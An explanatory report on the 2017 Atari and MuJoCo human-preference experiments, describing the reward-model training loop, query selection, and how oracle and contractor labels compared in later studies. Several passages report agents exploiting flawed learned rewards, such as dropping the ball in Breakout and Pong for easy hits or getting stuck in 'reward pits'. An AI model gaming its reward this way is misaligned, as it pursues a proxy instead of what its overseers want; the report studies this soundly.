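# What the 2017 Atari and MuJoCo human-preference experiments did and did not show

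## What were the experiments testing, and how were they run?

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training software agents without giving them a score. A person compared pairs of video clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned from several hundred or several thousand of these choices to predict what people would prefer, and the agent trained on those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. The method belongs to a family now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) calls the dominant technique for aligning decision-making agents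 with human intentions.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (in an Atari game, the last few frames of the screen), takes an action (a joystick move) and gets a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. Later rewards count for less than early ones. In the Atari runs, each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.99, so a point a hundred steps away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

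All of this assumes that someone can supply the reward. Atari games come with a score, but it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the two examples Christiano and colleagues gave, as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. Yet most people can tell at a glance whether a table is clean. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), uses a backflip as its running example, describing it as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

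Researchers already had ways to train an agent without a formula for the reward. In imitation learning, the agent copies a human demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program works out from the demonstration what reward the human seems to be pursuing. Both need a human who can do the task, which is a problem when the agent's body has many joints and doesn't resemble a person's. A person could instead give the rewards directly, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch. So Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, a reward model they called the reward predictor, on the behaviour that people judged, and used it to supply the reward for everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

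### The training loop

The system runs three processes at once, and none waits for the others. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post for general readers, describes them. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the reward model's current predictions. In the second, the system sends pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". In the third, the reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

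Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds (25 time steps) in the Atari games. Each answer to a query counts as one label, except "can't tell", which the system discards. A tie counts as a label with half its weight on each clip.

Because the reward model changes during training, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy towards actions that earned more reward. Earlier researchers had used these methods successfully with changing rewards. They used TRPO for the robots and A2C for Atari, mostly with settings that others had found to work on ordinary tasks. They tuned only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, because an agent that settles into a habit too early may never try actions that would earn a high reward under the updated model.

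The labels did not arrive evenly. In the Atari runs the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random, and the reward model made 200 passes over its early data before the agent began to learn at all, to lower the risk that a half-formed reward would push the policy somewhere it could not get back from. After that the labelling rate fell roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames so far: half speed at 5 million frames, a third at 10 million. The robot runs followed a similar curve, with a quarter of all comparisons coming from the untrained agent. When people did the labelling the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates. The Atari reward model also trained on nothing but the latest 3,000 labels, so in a run with 5,500 of them the oldest 2,500 had dropped out by the end. Both arrangements serve the same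 purpose, which is to keep the reward model accurate about what the agent is doing now. (Runs in which all the labels came at the start went badly.)

### From choices to a reward

How does a stack of "left" and "right" answers become a number for every time step? The reward model assigns each step of a clip a predicted reward, written r̂. Adding these up gives a total for each clip, and the totals give the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

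$$\hat{P}[\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum \hat{r}_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum \hat{r}_1\right) + \exp\left(\sum \hat{r}_2\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. The gap between two clips' totals gives the odds that a person picks one over the other, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

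Training then adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}[\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}] + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}[\text{clip 2} \succ \text{clip 1}] \right)$$

The label sets the weights μ₁ and μ₂ to 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie.

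In an example with invented numbers, clip 1 has four steps with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, totaling 2.0, and clip 2 has four with 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, totaling 1.0. The formula gives clip 1 a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of the time a person answers at random, picking either clip with equal probability. This changes the probability that the person chooses clip 1 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The loss for this pair is −log 0.71, or 0.35, if the person chooses clip 1, and −log 0.29, or 1.23, if the person chooses clip 2. In the second case, training raises clip 2's rewards and lowers clip 1's.

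The correction hardly matters when the totals are this close, but it does when they are far apart. Suppose clip 1 is ahead by 10 and a tired labeller hits the wrong key. Without the correction, the loss for that mistake is about 10, and training would change the reward model a lot to fit it. With the correction, the loss cannot rise above about 3. The plain formula doesn't account for the fact that people make careless mistakes at a more or less constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

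The loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step in both leaves the loss unchanged. The labels therefore cannot fix the zero point of the reward, so the researchers shifted the predictions to an average of zero. They also rescaled them to a constant spread. A label also doesn't identify which step made a clip better, so the network has to infer that from many overlapping comparisons.

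### Which pairs to show

Labeling takes human time, so it would help to ask only about pairs whose labels are informative. To find such pairs, the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each model learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set, so some labels appeared more than once and others not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the three models' outputs, after each was rescaled separately.

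To choose queries, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it would show, ran all three models on each pair, and kept the pairs where their predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that the left clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is high and the pair goes to a person. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the system drops the pair. OpenAI's post described the queries as the pairs where the agent is "most uncertain about which is better", which is a little loose, because three predictions of 0.5 are about as uncertain as predictions can be, yet the rule excludes those pairs. Excluding them makes sense, since the two clips may be equally good.

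Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and reported that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each possible answer would be, but left that to later work.

Later work has found a weakness in the disagreement rule but has not replaced it. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues tried to explain why elaborate query selection often barely beats random choice. They trained an agent to cross a simple two-dimensional space and plotted which clips the disagreement rule selected. Most showed behaviour that the current policy no longer produced, so the labels improved the reward model in regions the agent had left behind and did little for the agent. Choosing clips of recent behaviour instead gave a large improvement. This diagnosis applies only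 partly to the 2017 experiments, because Christiano and colleagues drew candidate pairs from the agent's latest interactions, according to the conference version of their paper. Hu and colleagues were testing a later method that draws on a long store of old experience.

The case for choosing queries by a rule rather than at random looks even weaker for language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an uncertainty-based rule with random choice on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule took about 20 times the computing time per round, and the gains in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers were negligible. It used the entropy of the model's answers and the gap in implied reward, with no ensemble, so the result bears more on the general idea than on the 2017 version. According to Zhou and Biyik, ensemble disagreement is still the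 most common uncertainty-based rule, and Bradley-Terry is the usual formula. They propose a method that tracks a probability distribution over reward models and picks the query expected to give the most information, which is close to what the 2017 researchers had wanted. On simulated control tasks, it needed as few labels as the other methods they tried, including ensembles, or fewer, and ran much faster.

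### The tasks, and what the researchers took out of them

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five involve locomotion: Hopper (one leg), Walker (two legs), Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant (four legs). In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. Pendulum and Double-pendulum are balancing tasks. The researchers included the simple Pendulum task because it was typical of the tasks in earlier studies. The seven Atari games are BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which DeepMind also used in its first paper on deep reinforcement learning in 2013.

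Each of these tasks has a built-in reward, either the game score or a formula in the simulator, which this report calls the true reward. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it to grade the agent's performance. They also used it for two comparisons. One used a synthetic oracle, a program that labels clips in place of a person and always prefers the clip that earned more true reward. The other, the baseline, was the same kind of agent trained directly on the true reward.

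The reward formulas for the robot tasks are simple, at most quadratic in distances, positions and velocities. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone. They chose a neural network so that the same design would also work for goals that have no simple formula.

Even when the reward is hidden, other features of the environment can reveal the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If the predicted rewards are mostly positive, an agent that stays up longer collects more of them, so it learns to stand regardless of how falling is labelled. The researchers removed these endings and instead added a penalty to the true reward, which the agent could learn about only through labels. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so that play became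 one continuous stream. When the oracle did the labelling, they replaced the end of the game with a penalty in every game but Pong.

The game screen could also reveal the true reward, because Atari games display the score and a network could learn to read it. The researchers therefore blacked out the score area in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

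Christiano and colleagues also changed the robot tasks for a different reason. The standard reward formulas include a penalty for large torques, which strain the joints, but a person watching a clip cannot see torque. They dropped the penalty on the ground that it made the formulas a poor representation of human preferences. That is reasonable, but it means the true reward in these experiments includes only what a viewer can judge. Scores from the paper are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the unmodified benchmarks, and the method was not tested on the part of the task that a viewer cannot see.

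### What the labellers knew

Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm provided most of the human labels. An author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. Each contractor compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each.

The researchers gave the contractors written instructions, which are printed in an appendix. These open with a general rule, to select the clip "in which better things happen", followed by a guide to what counts as better in each task. For Atari, the contractors first had to play the game themselves for five minutes.

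| Task | What the instructions told contractors to favour |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | Centre of the robot moving right; if roughly tied, the higher centre |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | Moving right as fast as possible |
| Ant | Standing upright, or failing that a high centre; if tied, faster movement to the right |
| Reacher | Green dot on the arm close to the red dot |
| Pendulum | Pole pointing roughly up |
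| Double-pendulum | Both poles pointing roughly up, cart near the centre of the track |
| BeamRider, Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships, not getting shot |
| Breakout | Hitting the ball, breaking blocks, not losing the ball |
| Enduro | Passing cars, not getting passed |
| Pong | Getting the ball past the opponent, not letting it past one's own paddle |
| Q*bert | Changing the colour of blocks, not falling off or meeting enemies |
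| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, picking up divers, not getting hit or running out of air |

Some of the guidance went beyond stating the goal and covered how to combine performance over time. For Reacher, contractors read that an arm that is near the target for a while and then far away is worse than one that stays at a middling distance throughout. A penalty on the square of the distance would give the same ranking, because distances of 0 and 2 add up to a penalty of 4, while 1 and 1 add up to only 2. A penalty on the distance itself would score the two arms equally. The contractors were therefore given part of the reward's mathematical form in words.

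Other rules told contractors to ignore how many lives an agent had left or which level it had reached and "just focus on what happens in the clip itself". The two clips in a pair almost never start from the same situation, so one agent may look better merely because it started in a better position. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, contractors were to treat it as average play. These rules bring a person's answer closer to what the oracle computes, which is the reward earned during the clip.

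On the benchmark tasks, the researchers knew the goal and described it in a sentence or two to people, whose clicks were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the policy. The experiment tested whether the policy would still reflect the goal after these steps. The process could have failed at any of them, and the researchers needed a known goal to grade the agent against. But this is a narrower test than whether people can convey a goal that nobody has managed to put into words. Where the written description differed from the reward formula, as it did for Ant, the agent was following the description, and this mattered for the results.

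### Two kinds of evaluation

Christiano and colleagues judged success in two ways. The first, which they called quantitative, applies when a known reward function generates the preferences. The agent should then earn a high total on that function, ideally close to what it would have earned by training on it directly. They used this evaluation for the fifteen benchmark tasks, with 700 human labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

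The evaluation was qualitative for goals that had no reward function. Someone stated the goal in ordinary language, a person watched the trained agent and judged whether it achieved the goal, and readers were given a video. The experiments tested three such behaviours: the Hopper doing backflips, the Cheetah moving forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro keeping level with the traffic instead of passing it. The authors provided the labels for all three themselves.

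The paper acknowledges that tasks without a reward function are the ones where the method would be useful in practice. But nearly all its measurements come from tasks that had a reward function, where the method was not strictly necessary. For tasks without one, the evidence is visual inspection of the behavior. The benchmarks are informative about those tasks to the extent that learning "move right" from clicks resembles learning "do a backflip" from clicks. The two are probably similar in many ways, but the paper does not measure how similar.

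The quantitative evaluation also assumes that the true reward generates the preferences. This is true by construction for the oracle, but how closely it holds for contractors depends on their instructions and attention. A low score with human labels could therefore mean that the method failed to learn what people wanted, or that it succeeded and people wanted something slightly different from what the score measures.

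### An old idea at a new scale

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" states that others had already considered the basic approach of learning from preferences. It describes its key contribution as scaling that approach up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour.

The 2017 experiments' method of questioning people closely follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Wilson and his colleagues showed an expert two short clips and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. They had the same motivation, which was that an expert may recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. They also chose queries by disagreement, though between policies instead of reward models, and found this could be substantially more efficient than choosing at random. But in the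 2012 work both clips had to start from the same state, the tasks were four small benchmarks such as balancing a bicycle, and the "expert" was a program that compared each clip with a target policy the researchers had designed by hand.

The overall loop comes from a French group. In *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), an agent demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the agent updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before trying again. The agent needed about 15 rankings to learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and about as many to learn to set drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. In these tests too, a program stood in for the expert. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) added a model of the user's mistakes and solved a pole-balancing task in two interactions, a bicycle task in 15 and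 a 25-square grid world in 30. They also taught a small humanoid robot to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand.

Those numbers are much smaller than 5,500, but the earlier systems also had fewer unknowns to estimate. They scored a behaviour as a weighted sum of a modest number of features, such as the share of time spent in each kind of situation, whereas an Atari reward model starts from raw pixels. The experts in the earlier work also had to judge whole runs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons while using less than ten times as much human time.

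By 2017 the field was large enough for *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) to run to 46 journal pages. A year earlier, *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) had presented an algorithm that learned policies for continuous actions from a small number of preferences.

A reviewer mentioned that last paper when Christiano and colleagues submitted theirs to NIPS, the main machine learning conference (now NeurIPS). NIPS's review page for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) shows that two of the three anonymous reviewers thought the advance was small. Reviewer 2 called the method a trivial extension of existing ones. Reviewer 3 found the contributions "rather incremental" and the method too close to earlier work such as Wirth's, and was unenthusiastic about a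 paper whose main algorithmic step was to add a neural network and move to MuJoCo and Atari. Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance because the problem was important and the experiments were well conducted, and the conference accepted the paper.

The objection seems fair as a judgment on the algorithm. Clip comparisons, a fitted reward, selection by disagreement and the Bradley-Terry formula all had precedents, which the paper cites. But nobody had shown that the combination would still work with deep networks for both the policy and the reward model, a reward that changes as the agent trains, and contractors comparing thousands of pairs of clips. This was an empirical question, so the paper's contribution rests entirely on its results.

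Scaling up also involved compromises, which Riad Akrour, lead author of the 2012 and 2014 papers, described in a 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*. The older methods searched for the behaviour that would make the best next question, whereas the 2017 system chose from behaviour the agent had already produced. It estimated its uncertainty with only three networks, and its selection rule may explore too much. Akrour said current deep methods need more than 500 labels per task, orders of magnitude more than the older approach. He thought this was likely too many for the application at hand, which was advising farmers on when to water and fertilise their crops.

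## How close did agents come to the baseline when a program supplied the labels?

In most of the 2017 runs, the labels came from the synthetic oracle, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward. With 700 of these labels, agents nearly matched the baseline on all eight robot tasks. They came close in some Atari games and fell well short in others. A different learning algorithm later got very different Atari scores from similar numbers of labels.

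### Why use a program?

An oracle supplies labels instantly and for free, so a researcher can repeat a run, or try it with half the labels, without hiring anyone for another five hours. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, around simulated labellers because real people are too slow for comparing many algorithms.

Failures are also easier to trace when a program supplies the labels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by a team that included three of the 2017 authors, lists four possible reasons for a low score. The reward model may fit the labels badly, or the agent may fail to earn the reward that the model predicts. The other two reasons apply only when people give the labels, since people may make mistakes or want something other than what earns points in the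 game.

Many Atari games award points rarely, so two clips of under two seconds often both earn nothing, and the oracle labels the pair a tie. Christiano and colleagues reported that ties never made up a large majority of their data and that they still carried information. A tie pulls the two predicted totals together, because the loss for that pair is lowest when the reward model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one clip shows the agent drifting and the other shows it firing at empty space, a tie trains the reward model to value them equally. But a reward model trained almost entirely on ties would learn little about what earns points.

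Enduro has the opposite problem. Its score rises continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the oracle then picks a winner. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward model never learned to reproduce these labels, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. The model still learned to recognise large events such as crashes, and the agent played well. An oracle's precision is not always an advantage, even when every label is correct, since Lee and colleagues found that a simulated labeller that called near-equal clips a tie was more useful than a strict oracle on a hard four-legged walking task.

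Losing a life takes no points away in most Atari games, so an oracle that only added up points would rate a clip of the agent's last death no lower than a clip of idle play. The end-of-game penalty is meant to fix this. Pong does not need one because each missed ball already loses the agent a point. Researchers have to choose the size of the penalty, and they can get it wrong. In the 2018 runs of Seaquest, a game about a submarine with a limited air supply, the penalty was so small that the agent did better by staying underwater and shooting than by coming up for air.

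### The robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels for each robot task and plotted the true reward over time. With 700 labels the agents nearly matched the baseline on every task. Their average performance was comparable, but training was less stable and varied more. With 1,400 labels they did slightly better than the baseline, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers did not discuss the 350-label runs when they described the curves.

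Seven hundred labels cover only 1,400 clips of 1.5 seconds each, or 35 minutes of behaviour, and a quarter of that shows an untrained robot moving at random. But the rewards in these tasks are simple formulas, so the result is a poor guide to how many labels a more complicated goal would need.

In another variant, the oracle reported the actual total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than using comparisons, even though a number contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues say this is probably because the scale of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the reward model to get the difference between two clips right. On the Atari games, the two versions performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

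Clip length also mattered. When the researchers cut each robot clip to a single time step and kept the number of labels at 700, performance fell so much that they thought they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The figure of 700 therefore applies only to clips of about the original length.

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) also trained agents with few labels. They chose queries in batches using the statistical theory of experimental design, and their agents were competitive with agents trained on the reward itself.

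### The Atari games

The 2017 paper misstates how many oracle labels the Atari agents received. Its introduction to the results gives 350, 700 and 1,400, the same counts as for the robots. These cannot be right, because every Atari run began with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent. The next few sentences discuss results with 3,300 labels, and the later experiments on variants of the method used 5,500.

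Agents did best in BeamRider and Pong, where they matched the baseline or came close to it with 3,300 labels. Those labels covered only 165,000 of the 50 million time steps in a run, or a third of 1%. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents eventually reached roughly the baseline's level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it but still improved a good deal. The Space Invaders agent often cleared the first level, and the Breakout agent scored 20, or 50 with enough labels.

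The agent did not learn Enduro from oracle labels, but the baseline struggled too, because an agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever passes another car. An agent could therefore come close to the baseline without having learned to race. In the other games too, the baseline is the score that one particular algorithm reached with the true reward, which may be well below the best possible score.

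### Similar labels, a different learning algorithm

In their 2018 follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues mainly set out to combine preferences with demonstrations by an expert player. They used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. They also ran a version without demonstrations, which is close to the 2017 method but trains the agent with DQN.

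The 2017 algorithm adjusts the policy directly, while DQN learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN also stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. A changing reward model could make this stored experience misleading, so the 2018 system recalculated the rewards with the current model each time it reused an old step.

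Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores of their agents trained without demonstrations with the 2017 scores. They labelled the 2017 algorithm A3C, but the 2017 runs used A2C, its synchronous version.

| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
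| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Neither algorithm is better across the board. DQN went from nothing to 1,600 in Enduro and scored five times as much in Breakout, but it got less than a third of the earlier score in BeamRider. The number of labels cannot account for this. The DQN agents had more labels than the A3C agents and still did worse in BeamRider, where doubling their labels lowered the score further. (With only a few runs per setting, a drop from 4,000 to 3,000 may be chance.)

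Ibarz and colleagues attributed the differences to the change of algorithm. That probably explains most of them, but they also used one reward model instead of three, chose clips at random instead of by disagreement, and kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000. The evidence for their explanation is strongest in Enduro, because A3C did badly there even when it trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on simulated robots. They rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm and tested it against PEBBLE, a method that reuses stored experience, giving both the same kind of initial exploration and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE did better in most environments, by a wide margin on tasks where a robot arm handles objects.

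A score from preference learning therefore depends on both the labels and the learning algorithm. It makes little sense to say how many labels Breakout needs without naming the algorithm.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues compared their full method, which used demonstrations and oracle labels, with published scores for the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the true reward. The learned reward led to lower scores in seven of the nine games and higher scores in Pong and Private Eye. The shortfall was modest in BeamRider (4,100 against 5,170) and huge in Seaquest (500 against 12,400). They objected that the comparison is unfair to their method because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, and an agent that saw the true reward on only 1% of its steps would do very badly. That objection is reasonable for comparing how efficiently two methods use feedback, but it doesn't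 help judge how good the finished agent is.

### What a correct label leaves out

An oracle's labels are always correct, but each one contains much less information than the rewards it is based on. In an example from Ibarz and colleagues, a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is compared with a clip worth 11 or one worth 100, because it loses both times. To learn that 100 is much more than 11, the reward model needs other comparisons that link the two, such as those in which a clip worth 50 beats the 11 and loses to the 100.

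An oracle can give the same labels for two tasks in which the agent should act differently. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some positive amount. If the win is 11, the gamble earns 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the win is 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. In both cases, an oracle comparing the three outcomes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. A reward model could therefore fit every label, even with an unlimited supply of them, and still teach the agent the wrong action.

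A labeller who makes the right kind of mistakes would reveal more about the reward than one who makes none. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person prefers a total of 11 to a total of 10 about 73% of the time, and a total of 100 to a total of 10 practically always. With enough repeated answers, the percentages reveal the size of each gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that unlimited comparisons with this kind of noise determine the reward more precisely than unlimited perfect ones. Depending on the environment, perfect comparisons determine the reward at best up to its scale, and at worst only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so careless labelling would not give the same benefit.

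The missing reward sizes probably matter less for the 2017 Atari scores than these examples suggest. The standard setup for these games limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so the baseline also trained as if 10, 11 and 100 points were all worth 1. It still beat the oracle-trained agents in Breakout and Space Invaders. Reward sizes do matter in the robot tasks, and the oracle-trained agents did well there. One plausible reason is that the oracle adds up 15 to 60 small rewards in each robot clip, so its labels compare many different combinations of rewards and gradually narrow down their sizes.

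The oracle also ignores everything outside the clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not yet touched the wall, so it has lost no points. In the other, it avoids a crash with only a scrape and receives a small penalty. The oracle picks the first clip, although most people would probably pick the second.

The 2017 oracle runs can show how many correct answers were enough for a given algorithm on a given task, where "correct" means agreeing with the points earned in the clip. They cannot show whether people answer that way. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a small delivery game, including what each event was worth. The points earned in each clip predicted their choices better than chance, but predictions were better still with a measure that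 also counted how good the clip's starting and ending positions were. People also make errors, unlike the oracle. When Lee and colleagues made a simulated labeller give the wrong answer 10% of the time, methods that had worked well with perfect labels often did poorly.

Researchers still rely heavily on oracles, which are scripted labellers with access to the true reward. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on training robots with feedback from AI models, notes that many systems and benchmarks assume one, and Zhou and Biyik used only oracle labels in their main experiments. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) attributes the use of oracles in robotics to cost. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared the usual oracle's labels with those from a crowd of people on three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running) and found the oracle a good proxy only in some circumstances.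 They also found that agents trained on the two sets of labels could perform about equally well even when the labels did not agree closely.

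## Were real people's labels as good as the program's?

In the 2017 experiments, people's labels usually worked as well as the same number of labels from the program, or slightly less well. In later comparisons, people's labels have done anywhere from clearly worse to clearly better. Careless mistakes explain only part of the difference. Much of the rest seems to depend on whether people want the behavior that gets a high true reward.

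### The 2017 comparison

On the robot tasks other than Ant, Christiano and colleagues found that 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 labels from the program, depending on the task. On Ant, the human labels worked clearly better than the program's, apparently because people were instructed to favour an upright robot, which helped it learn.

An author labelled two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. Those results are weak evidence about non-experts, because that labeller knew how the algorithm would use each answer. The other six tasks are evidence about contractors, with a single human run on each. On Hopper, one of the six, the agent progressed irregularly, and the researchers attributed this to a contractor who departed from the labelling schedule.

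On most Atari games, an agent trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as one trained on 5,500 oracle labels, or slightly worse. It often did about as well as one trained on 3,300 oracle labels, which is 40% fewer. The researchers tested the oracle at only a few label counts, including 3,300, so the 40% figure probably reflects which oracle curve was closest to the human one rather than a measured exchange rate between the two kinds of label. The exceptions were Enduro, where human labels worked far better than the oracle's, and Q\*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

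Christiano and colleagues suggested that people's labels did less well than the program's because people make mistakes, contractors labelling the same run may apply different standards, and contractors work at uneven rates, which can bunch the labels in a narrow part of the game.

Human labels came at an uneven rate because contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, whereas the oracle labelled without gaps. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, an hour's work yields 720 to 1,200 labels, all about an agent at roughly the same stage of training. Those labels could make up about a quarter to two fifths of the 3,000 that the Atari reward model kept. Training took about a day and labelling about five hours, so for most of a run the agent kept changing while nobody was labelling.

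The researchers thought a better outsourcing process might fix the disagreements and the uneven timing. They did not test the three explanations separately, so the 2017 results do not show how much of the shortfall came from people's judgment and how much from their working hours.

### Mistakes or different aims?

Ibarz and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018 and explained the results in more detail. Unlike the agents in the 2017 experiment, theirs started from an expert's demonstrations. They then learned from 3,400 or 6,800 labels, given by either the oracle or contractors. Human labels gave better results only in BeamRider. They gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare, and similar results in most of the other games.

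Here too, the oracle had the advantage of labelling more often. It labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of training, whereas the contractors labelled about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps.

Ibarz and colleagues checked what the reward models had learned from the contractors' labels by plotting learned reward against game score, with both summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If a reward model matches the score, the points fall on a straight line. Models trained on oracle labels generally came close to this, especially over the longer stretches. Models trained on human labels did not match the score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games where the agents did badly.

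In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The 2017 instructions for Breakout list hitting the ball ahead of breaking blocks. If the 2018 contractors read similar wording, they may have been following it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. They also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour in what the researchers called "reward pits".

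These are all differences in aim. To measure the effect of plain mistakes, the researchers made the oracle, which had the right aim, give wrong answers at several fixed rates. They kept everything else the same as in the human runs with 6,800 labels. The contractors had mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

Mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the results in Breakout and Pong, and the main explanation is the contractors' different priorities. In Montezuma's Revenge, both mistakes and priorities contributed. That game is probably sensitive to errors because points are rare. Most pairs are ties, so each wrong answer among the remaining labels counts for more.

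The tolerance in the other games is not very surprising, because the training loss already allows for people answering at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so the allowance covers an error rate of 5%. But the oracle's errors in this test were random, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. If a contractor misreads the same situation every time, the errors don't cancel out, and nothing in the labels distinguishes the misreading from a preference.

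How much random error an agent can tolerate also depends on the learning method. Lee and colleagues had found that a 10% error rate was enough to spoil several methods on simulated robots. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that first learns how the environment behaves without labels, then uses preferences to infer the task. Its performance on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot declined only gradually as they raised the share of wrong labels to 20%.

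### Fifty people for every pair

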